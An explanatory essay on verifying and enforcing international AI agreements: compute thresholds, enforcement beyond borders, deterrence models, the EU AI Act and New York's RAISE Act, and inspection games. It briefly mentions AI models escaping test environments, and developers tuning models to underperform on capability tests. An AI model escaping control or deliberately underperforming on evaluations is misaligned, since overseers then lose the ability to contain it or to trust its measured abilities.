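# Verification and defection in international AI agreements: why deterrence weakens beyond a jurisdiction's reach

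## What would an AI agreement require, and what counts as defection?

In an international AI agreement, two or more states accept obligations about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use artificial intelligence. Governments have reason to want one because an advanced system might help someone build a pathogen or attack a power grid, or might act in ways its developers cannot control. A race between rivals also pushes each of them to skimp on the testing that would reveal such problems. But governments also have a reason to break an agreement, because a state that keeps developing AI while the others hold back may gain a military or economic lead.

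Because of that temptation, a promise alone gives little assurance. The parties also need verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying, and deterrence, which means preventing an act by making a party expect to lose more than it gains. Inside a country, regulators, police and courts provide most of both. But a state's power to arrest, seize, inspect or compel (its enforcement jurisdiction) normally stops at its own border, and there is no world police force to act beyond it. Defection means breaking an agreement one has joined, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. The temptation to defect depends first on what the parties have promised.

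### Three kinds of commitment

The least demanding commitment is to notify other states of incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment or an AI-run cyberattack starting to spread across borders. It does not require any state to slow AI development. The duty starts only after the event, and the state where it happened usually decides whether it was serious enough to report. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes such schemes as confidence-building measures, a practice with a long Cold War history. Rivals voluntarily become more transparent to each other so that an accident is less likely to escalate. A government that hides an incident avoids embarrassment but gains little advantage over its rival.

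A promise to declare training runs goes further, requiring each state to report every run above a certain size, including who is carrying it out and where. This does not restrain development either, but others can in principle prove a breach by showing that a large run is missing from the list. It also obliges a state to reveal information that its companies and military would rather keep private.

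The most restrictive commitments are a cap, under which no one trains above a given size, and a pause, under which everyone stops for a period or until the parties agree to resume. Defectors gain the most from breaking these commitments, because they advance while everyone else holds back. A cap also depends on declarations, since inspectors need a list of known activity to recognise what is missing from it. Stricter agreements therefore need better verification, because a defector stands to gain more from breaking them.

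### Why compute is the usual thing to count

For a declaration rule or a cap, negotiators usually measure compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. They use it as a substitute for their real concern, capability, meaning what a finished model can do. A capability test comes after training, its result depends on who designed it, and a developer can tune a model to do badly on it.

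Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on a very large body of examples. All of this is arithmetic, and the unit of account is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. For an ordinary language model a standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

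where a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Specialised chips do this work. A common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a real training run it might manage 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP occupies about 290,000 for the same period. If each chip draws around 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, the smaller run needs about 4 megawatts and the larger one about 400, which is the output of a mid-sized power station. Newer chips are faster, so a modern developer would need fewer of them, but still a great many.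 The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that also contain the networks, power supply and cooling they need.

Compute is preferred over training data, program code and finished models because anyone can copy those onto a drive and carry them over a border. Chips have to be manufactured, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A few hundred megawatts of electricity are also hard to hide. A cheater can use fewer chips for longer, but with 29,000 H100s the larger run would take 1,000 days.

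Compute is still an imperfect proxy for the capabilities that worry people. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold get stronger each year. The rules for counting compute matter as much as the threshold itself. A treaty would have to settle whether the total includes the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follows the first stage, whether an older model's FLOP count toward a new model built on it, and how to treat a run that a developer splits between two sites. Without such rules, a party could exceed the threshold in substance and sincerely deny that it had broken the agreement. Another difficulty is what inspectors could establish about a run.

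### States A, B and O

Suppose two states, A and B, sign an agreement to declare all training above 10²⁵ FLOP and to pause all training above 10²⁷ FLOP until both consent to resume. The numbers are illustrative, though the European Union's AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission when its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A third state, O, has its own chips and capable engineers but does not join. O is a non-party, a state that never joined an agreement or has withdrawn from it, and so has no obligations under it.

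The arrangement can fail in four ways.

| What happens | Is it defection? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| A firm in A secretly trains above the pause threshold | Not by A, unless A's government ordered the run or knowingly let it go on | A's own regulators, police and courts |
| B's government runs a secret project above the pause threshold | Yes | A, with whatever means it has outside B's territory |
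| B announces that it is leaving and resumes training | Not if B follows the agreed exit terms, after which it is a non-party | A, which can resume training itself or offer B better terms |
| O trains above both thresholds | No, because O has promised nothing | A and B, by pressure or inducement, with no claim under the agreement |

The firm's offence and a government's are distinct on paper but hard to tell apart from a distance. Suppose B's satellites pick up an undeclared data centre in A. The images look the same whether a company hid the site from A's government or A's government built it. A can settle the matter by raiding the building and showing B what was inside. If A does nothing, B will reasonably begin to suspect that the firm had permission. A's inaction can therefore turn a private crime into a state's defection, even if the firm does nothing new.

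Many treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice, and a state that does so has not broken the agreement. Withdrawal may still be as dangerous to A as a violation. B could spend its years of membership lawfully buying chips and building data centres, as long as no single run passes the threshold, then give notice and start an enormous run as soon as the notice period ends. This would be a breakout, a secret or sudden advance meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. If B instead starts the run without giving notice, while the agreement still binds it, that is open defection.

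O's conduct can hurt A and B as much as any cheating between them, and their pause improves O's position because two of its competitors have stopped. O also weakens the agreement from within, because B's leaders can cite O as a reason to withdraw, and a firm in A that dislikes the pause can move its engineers to O and train models there, outside the reach of A's police.

### Detecting, attributing and responding

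To deter any of this, A must complete three steps in order. It must first detect a violation such as B's secret project by establishing that a run above the threshold took place. Evidence of a large building with a large power supply is not enough. A must then attribute the run, because the chips might belong to B's army or a private company, or a foreign customer might be renting them over the internet, and each case calls for a different response. Finally, A must respond with a penalty that hurts B and that B expected before it started.

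B is penalized only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that A detects 80% of secret runs, correctly attributes 90% of those, and penalizes B in half of the cases it attributes correctly. B then faces a penalty for 36% of its secret runs. Detecting every run would raise this only to 45%.

The importance of detection, attribution and response differs across the four failures. A can search its own firm's premises, question employees and send the guilty to prison, so all three steps are within its powers. All three are hard against B's secret project. When B withdraws openly, or O races ahead, everyone knows who is training, so detection and attribution are hardly an issue. Better inspection adds very little in those two cases, and any deterrent A has must come from the response.

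### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement like the one between A and B exists. The United States and China, which build the most advanced AI systems, have promised each other talks and a way to report incidents, but neither has accepted a binding, verified limit on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

The current round of diplomacy began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026, after which the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI (Sheehan 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). In September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a mechanism for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead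 of Trump-Xi talks*).

Both governments confirmed the outline when the visit ended. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) listed the same two items, using the administration's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence" or SI. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on details. On September 25, the day before these statements appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) noted that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, and neither announcement amounted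 to one.

By November the channel was still a plan. Bessent said that the United States and China would use the coming dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met there on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

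That understanding rests so far on Bessent's word. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account doesn't mention military use. Bessent himself said at one point in the interview that the pledge covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major military actions". An air force that let software choose minor targets would break the first version but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The two countries set a precedent in 2024, when they agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both statements concern the use of AI or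 of weapons, and neither limits what anyone may train.

Lonergan writes that the September measures have no enforcement or verification mechanism, do not change the balance of AI power, and are not arms control. The US and Chinese governments also differ on how much further to go. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews described the contrast in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

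Sheehan judged in July that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for now, but he still argues for talks. He says leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety testing will assume there is none and race harder, whereas talks often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He concedes that talks don't guarantee action and may not be enough as the technology advances. From them, A would learn a good deal about how well B's officials understand the danger, but almost nothing about whether B has a hidden data centre. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

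## Why does a legal penalty weaken at the border?

One way to enforce an AI agreement is to write its limits into national law and punish whoever breaks them. Governments already do this for other dangerous conduct, and the European Union and New York now have AI statutes that carry fines. Punishment works well against people and companies that the state can reach. Adding one term to economists' simple model of deterrence shows how quickly a penalty weakens when the violator is in another country.

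### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the expected utility from it exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If the offence yields an income Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is worth f in money, the expected utility is

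p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the person values each outcome. For someone who is neutral about risk, and so cares only about the average result, this reduces to a comparison between the gain from offending and the probability of punishment times its size.

If deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, a government can catch half as many offenders, double the sentence, and deter just as many people for less money. Becker suggests that such savings help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly while catching few offenders. The same reasoning would suggest that an AI agreement could compensate for the difficulty of punishing foreign violators by raising the fine.

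Becker's p is the probability of conviction, and inside a country conviction normally leads to punishment. Across a border it may not, so it helps to separate two things. Let p be the probability that State A detects a violation and attributes it correctly, and let r be its reach, the probability that it can actually impose the penalty on a violator it has detected. With a gain G and a penalty F, violating pays when

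G > p × r × F.

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction after arrest. A border adds another probability to that series.

If a violation is worth $10 million and A has an even chance of detecting it (p = 0.5), the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it at full reach (r = 1). At r = 0.1, the penalty must exceed $200 million.

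A legislature can easily write 200 into a statute. Collecting it is another matter, because a violator can lose only what A is able to take: its bank accounts and buildings in A, the liberty of staff who live or travel there, and its future sales to A's customers. Call the total value of all this the violator's exposure, E. The penalty it has to fear is whichever is smaller, the fine or the exposure, so violating pays when

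G > p × r × min(F, E).

Suppose a foreign firm has an exposure of 50. At full reach, any fine above 20 deters it, since A could collect that much. At a reach of 0.1, the most the firm can expect to lose is 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 = 2.5, against a gain of 10. Raising the fine above 50 doesn't increase that loss. No fine deters the firm unless r exceeds 0.4. Even if A detected every violation, the expected loss would be only 5 at a reach of 0.1.

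Becker's argument that a more severe penalty can make up for a lower probability of punishment therefore holds only up to the cap on severity. In practice, A's reach and the firm's exposure tend to fall together, because a firm with no business in A has little that A can take, and A has few ways to take it.

### What a state may do outside its territory

A state's legal reach weakens at its border partly because of distance, but mainly because of law. The classic authority is a dispute that began on August 2, 1926, when a French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and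 a small fine. France protested that only its own courts could try a French officer over a collision at sea.

The two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. Its 1927 judgment held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it, but that on its own territory it has wide discretion to apply its laws to things that happened abroad. Lawyers call the power to make rules prescriptive jurisdiction, and a state can often extend it to conduct abroad. The power to enforce those rules, called enforcement jurisdiction, stops at the border unless the other state consents.

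Turkey won on the President's casting vote after the judges split six to six (Moore, in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*). Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, but the distinction between making rules and enforcing them remains standard.

Turkey could punish Demons because his ship docked in Constantinople. Had the *Lotus* turned back to France, Turkish law would have condemned his conduct equally, but he would have gone home. In the model, r rose from almost zero to 1 when he stepped ashore.

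The border also makes detection harder. The court remarked that a warship that came upon such a collision would break international law by sending an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. By the same principle, A's investigators can't enter a data centre in B to count the chips. If that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 while r is 0.1, the penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 rises from 200 to 500.

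The exception is when the host government consents. Under an extradition treaty, one state agrees to hand over suspects whom another wants to try, and an AI agreement could likewise admit foreign inspectors. But the host government still has to honour that agreement when asked, and it has the least reason to do so when the secret project is its own.

### Can severity make up for poor reach?

Raising the fine to offset poor reach has another weakness. In studies of ordinary crime, doubling p, r or F does not have the same effect, although the formula treats them as equivalent. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, goes further and calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

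Nagin infers from a few careful studies that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending when people in Florida turn 18, even though they then move to the adult courts and face much heavier penalties. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People who faced 25 years or more for a third serious felony had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but the cost of imprisoning them probably exceeded the benefit.

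Short punishments can work well when they are nearly certain. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a brief spell in jail gave people who owed court fines a strong incentive to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin observes that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. People paid because detection led to something they wanted to avoid. Even if a satellite let A find every hidden data centre in B, the certainty of detection would not deter B if nothing followed from the discovery.

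It is uncertain how far these results apply to companies and governments. Becker showed that offenders who respond more to probability than to severity must enjoy taking risks, at least in the relevant range of punishments. Cautious offenders would respond more to severity, because they fear a small chance of ruin more than a large chance of a modest loss. A ministry or a company with a legal department may well be more cautious than a burglar. The research is therefore weaker evidence against huge penalties for states than against long sentences for burglars. The exposure cap is a more serious obstacle to huge penalties, since it applies whatever the violator's attitude to risk.

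### Indicting another government's hackers

Since 2014, US prosecutors have brought criminal charges against foreign hackers and online propagandists who they believe were working for other states. These cases are a closer test of what punishment achieves when the accused are largely beyond a country's reach. Prosecutors need evidence strong enough to persuade a grand jury or a judge, so by the time charges appear, detection and attribution have largely succeeded, and the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone can arrest the accused.

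Such cases rarely lead to an arrest. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted 24 of them against 93 people from China, Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and found that only 6% of those charged had been arrested. With r = 0.06 and the other numbers as before, a penalty would have to exceed about 333 to deter a gain of 10. The 6% is a rough guide, since the count leaves out indictments that prosecutors were keeping secret in the hope of an arrest. State backing seems to matter as well as distance. The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) found that indictments of ordinary cybercriminals were more likely to lead to arrests, extraditions or convictions than those of state-backed hackers.

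Analysts dispute whether the charges changed any government's behaviour. Hinck and Maurer call the effect unclear, and note that China kept stealing US companies' trade secrets while a 2015 agreement to stop the practice broke down. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, wrote that on the public record the strategy "appears to be a magnificent failure". *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (Pomerleau, 2019) also quotes his caveat that nobody outside government can tell how the charges worked alongside trade measures and secret cyber operations.

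The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that the indictments may deter individual hackers from working for particular states, and that they serve purposes other than arrest. Hinck and Maurer add that the detailed evidence in an indictment makes an accusation more credible and helps potential victims defend themselves. These benefits are real, but most come from publicity, and the indictments do little direct harm to the government that gave the orders.

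In 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in Milan at the FBI's request, and in April 2026 Italy extradited him to Texas. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, officers of China's Ministry of State Security directed him to hack American universities that were researching COVID-19. An FBI official said the case showed that the bureau's reach "extends well beyond U.S. borders", but the arrest was possible because Xu went to Milan and Italy was willing to help, much as Demons's ship had gone to Constantinople.

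Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large, and the department names no ministry officer as a defendant. Xu appeared in an American court six years after the first alleged intrusions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the case a rare instance of a Chinese hacker facing a US court and says Chinese hacking of American targets has markedly increased.

### What the AI statutes can reach

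The European Union's AI Act uses the freedom that the *Lotus* judgment left to lawmakers. Its *Article 2* covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Article 54* also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on that market, which gives regulators someone on their own territory to deal with.

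The penalties are large. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for these providers at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine on a provider that refuses to let officials evaluate a model. Its powers to investigate and fine took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, but says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies.

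A fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A fine that large could outweigh the gain from many violations. Christoph also warns that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, has too few staff for its task. Understaffing lowers p even where the law's reach is excellent.

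The maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover, but what the company would lose by leaving Europe depends on its business there. A provider with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, for example, faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it makes €1 billion a year in profit from Europe, it will pay the fine and stay. If it makes only €50 million, the fine would exceed even ten years of European profit, and the company may prefer to leave. The Commission could then collect only from the assets the company still had in Europe, because courts elsewhere generally don't collect another government's penal fines unless a treaty obliges them to.

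The Act's exclusions are a larger problem for an agreement like A and B's. The Act does not cover AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. B's secret government project could therefore fall outside it, as could a foreign company that trained an enormous model for internal use and never offered it in Europe, yet a training cap would have to apply to both.

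New York's law has a different weakness, which is its low penalties. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Few American developers could easily give up New York's customers, so reach is hardly an issue. But legislators have already cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

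The same amendment defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest such company, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. On Christoph's figures, Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. With p = 0.5 and full reach, the expected penalty for a first violation is $500,000. The smallest covered developer has almost $10 million in revenue a week, so if skipping a promised safety test let it release a model a week early, the gain could easily exceed the expected penalty. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

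New York's fine may be adequate for its purpose, because the state mostly requires developers to disclose and report, which costs them much less than stopping a training run would. A proven violation could also bring bad publicity and lost customers. But if the same fine enforced a cap on training, a company that expected to make hundreds of millions of dollars from a forbidden model could treat the fine as a minor business expense.

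### When the law binds only one side

Suppose A writes the pause into its criminal law, sets heavy penalties and hires enough inspectors. Firms in A that break the pause are then almost certain to be punished, and A can reach nearly everything they own. Firms in O, the state that never joined, sell only to customers in O and have nothing in A to lose.

Suppose the forbidden training run would earn 10 for whichever firm carries it out. A's firm obeys the law and gives up the 10. O's firm trains the model, earns the 10, and uses its better product to take business worth 3 from A's firm. The law leaves A's firm 13 worse off than if it alone had trained the model, and costs O's firm nothing. A still benefits from the law, especially if its main fear is an accident in one of its own laboratories. But its firm loses money, and A remains exposed to whatever O's model can do.

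The same imbalance can arise between A and B, even though both have signed and promised to police their own companies. If A's prosecutors are diligent and B's ignore violations, only A's companies will be restrained, even if the two countries' laws are identical. A's companies will suspect this whether or not it is true, and A can't raid offices in B to find out.

Defenders of national regulation can reasonably reply that many foreign firms want A's customers, so A has some power over them, though how much varies. The EU's experience supports this. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American, among the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. European police cannot search their American headquarters, but the companies have a large European market to protect. Meta declined to sign, but it is still subject to the EU's AI Act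 and can expect more requests for information.

A can also extend its reach a little by requiring firms to have a local representative, and more by acting together with other large markets, because a firm that could survive without A's market might not survive without those of A and all its allies. The effect depends on what the firm sells and to whom. A developer that offers its model as a free download may have many users in A but almost no revenue there to lose.

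| Who breaks the limit | What A could take | What a larger fine adds |
|---|---|---|
| A firm based in A | Premises, accounts, the liberty of its staff | A lot, until it exceeds what the firm can pay |
| A foreign firm with many customers in A | Its sales and assets in A | Something, up to the value of that business |
| A foreign firm with no business in A | The liberty of staff who travel to A or to a country that would extradite them | Almost nothing |
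| Another government | Very little that a court may touch | Nothing |

Market access is least useful to A against B's government. A secret state project has no customers in A, its officials can stay in B, and state immunity generally prevents A's courts from trying B for its acts as a government. A could still cut off B's supply of chips, restrict B's trade or resume its own training. But A's leaders would have to choose those measures and accept the consequences, and B might doubt that they would.

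## What can hold an agreement together when no court stands above the parties?

If A's courts cannot punish B's government, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even without a higher authority to compel it. We can work out when B would prefer to keep it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

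### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose A and B each decide whether to hold back or to advance. A state gets T if it advances alone, C if both hold back, R if both race, and S if it holds back while its rival advances. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest payoff, followed by C, R and S. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the four outcomes are:

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
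| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A advances | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by advancing and only 3 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and nothing by holding back. Each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Learning more about B's intentions would not help, because A gains by breaking the pause even when it is certain that B will keep it, and only a later penalty can outweigh that gain.

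In a stag hunt, C is larger than T. The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag together but can catch only a hare alone. Suppose untested AI is so dangerous to the state that builds it that advancing alone is worth 3, while mutual restraint is worth 5. A now wants to hold back if B does, though it still prefers to race if B races. What A mainly needs is reassurance. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, restraint is the better choice when

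q × C + (1 − q) × S ≥ q × T + (1 − q) × R,

which rearranges to q ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)]. With these payoffs A needs to be only one-third confident in B.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. Verification could then be far from perfect, because a state would not need to be certain that its rival was complying, and it would need less certainty the worse a race would be. But this holds only if a state endangers itself by advancing alone. If only a two-sided race is disastrous, a state may still gain more by advancing alone than by mutual restraint, and it would then be tempted to advance even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

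*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses, and competition drives safety work down to the minimum. The formula leaves out accidents because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over one's own AI as a later one. Leaders who expected both dangers within a few years would have less reason to accept that omission.

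*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement. It assumes that neither values winning at more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. A simplified calculation gives a similar threshold. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe both 0, then defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when it carries no risk of catastrophe, and less than 1 once that risk passes 11%. The threshold is higher if leaders value winning more.

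A and B may also disagree about which game they are in. If A's leaders fear an accident and B's do not, B will still advance even if A reassures it completely. A can't be sure what B's leaders believe, so a carefully designed agreement should be able to hold even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How long can cheating go unseen?

An agreement is more likely to hold if the game continues. Suppose A and B face the same choice every period, and each holds back until it finds the other advancing, after which both race permanently. The discount factor, d, is the weight B gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It is low if B's leaders are impatient or think the relationship may soon end.

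If B keeps the agreement, it receives C in every period, which is worth C / (1 − d) in total. If it cheats and A notices after one period, it receives T once and R from then on, which is worth T + d × R / (1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so B complies if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one.

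A imposes this penalty by resuming its own training, which requires no police in B and no extradition treaty, so the penalty's reach in the penalty formula is close to 1. The threat is also believable, because if B cheats, A gets a payoff of 1 from racing and 0 from holding back.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If A takes k periods to notice, B collects T in each of them before its payoff falls to R, and the condition becomes

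dᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

At d = 0.9, 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, so the agreement survives a lag of six periods but not seven. If B's leaders are more patient and d is 0.95, it survives a lag of up to thirteen periods.

The race need not last forever to deter cheating. At d = 0.9, two periods of racing are enough if A notices the cheating after one period, and five are enough if A takes three periods to notice. After a breach, both sides would do better by restarting the pause, so B may count on A to forgive it. A can do so and still deter cheating, as long as it races for that many periods first.

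All this assumes that A can always get back to R by resuming. If B's head start lasts, A may not be able to get back. The time available for a response then depends on how fast computing power grows, which is the subject of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

### Why would an inspector keep inspecting?

Inspections use up money and political goodwill, and A may stop conducting them. Suppose an inspection uses up an amount c and saves A from a loss D if B is cheating. As before, B gains G from cheating successfully and suffers a penalty F if A catches it. A decides whether to inspect and B decides whether to cheat, each without knowing the other's choice.

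If A always inspected, B would comply. But if B always complied, A would be wasting its money and would stop, and then B would start to cheat. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides end up acting unpredictably. B cheats just often enough to make A indifferent between inspecting and staying at home, which happens when the probability of cheating times D equals c. A inspects just often enough to make B indifferent between cheating and complying. The results are

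probability that B cheats = c / D
probability that A inspects = G / (G + F).

The penalty F does not appear in the first formula, so raising it does not change how often B cheats. If c is 1, D is 20, and both G and F are 10, B cheats 5% of the time and A inspects half the time. If the penalty rises to 40, B still cheats 5% of the time, but A inspects only 20% of the time.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion about crime in general. He coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent's behavior as a given probability, like the chance of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed, for example, faces police who also make choices. Becker's model of punishment holds the probability of conviction constant when the penalty changes, but in Tsebelis's game that probability falls as the penalty rises.

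The result is fragile, though. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport who keep the fines they collect. The rate of fare-dodging then equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces cheating by making checks more worthwhile. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) summarises a reply to Tsebelis by the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen. They found that penalties matter again if offenders choose how much to offend rather than just whether to, or if the enforcer can announce a policy first and stick to it. The first condition could hold for an AI agreement, since a state can exceed a training cap by a little or a lot.

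For a treaty, the more useful finding is probably that the inspector gains from being able to commit to a strategy. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is committed to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that the inspector should commit to the same random schedule as before, and that the other side's best response is then to comply every time. With the penalty at 40, A still inspects 20% of the time, but B no longer cheats. A's average loss falls from 1 to 0.2, and the remaining loss comes only from the inspections. A harsher penalty now helps A, because A can inspect less often and B will still comply.

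A's promise to inspect is not enough, because each time B complies, A is tempted to skip the next inspection. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, with odds both sides can check, that decides whether an inspection takes place. A treaty could put an international body with its own budget and staff in charge of the wheel. The International Atomic Energy Agency does inspections for the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but a body like it would also need the power to keep inspecting when its members lost interest.

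Von Stengel's results also point to a danger in inspection quotas. If B knows how many inspections A has left, B complies until A has used the last one and cheats in every period after that. A treaty that allowed three inspections a year could leave B free to cheat for the rest of the year after the third visit.

Inspectors also miss violations. In Avenhaus's arms-control version of the game, the chance of detection must exceed G / (G + F), which is 20% in the example. If each visit finds only half of all violations, A must inspect 40% of the time. If it finds fewer than a fifth, even constant inspection will not deter B. More sensitive tests catch more cheating but raise more false alarms, which harm both sides. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can still secure compliance by announcing in advance how sensitive its tests will be and accepting the false alarms that follow.

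B could also breach the agreement without choosing to, if it fails to control its own companies. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies a continuing relationship in which the inspected party controls its compliance only imperfectly. In the arrangement that is best for the inspector, inspections follow a predictable cycle. If the inspected party reports a breach itself, it pays a fine and the inspections stop until it is back in compliance. For an AI agreement, this suggests making B better off reporting a company's breach than hiding it.

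### What follows detection?

An inspector's report deters B only if A acts on it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", when diplomats were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his view that a government considering a violation would also ask whether it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

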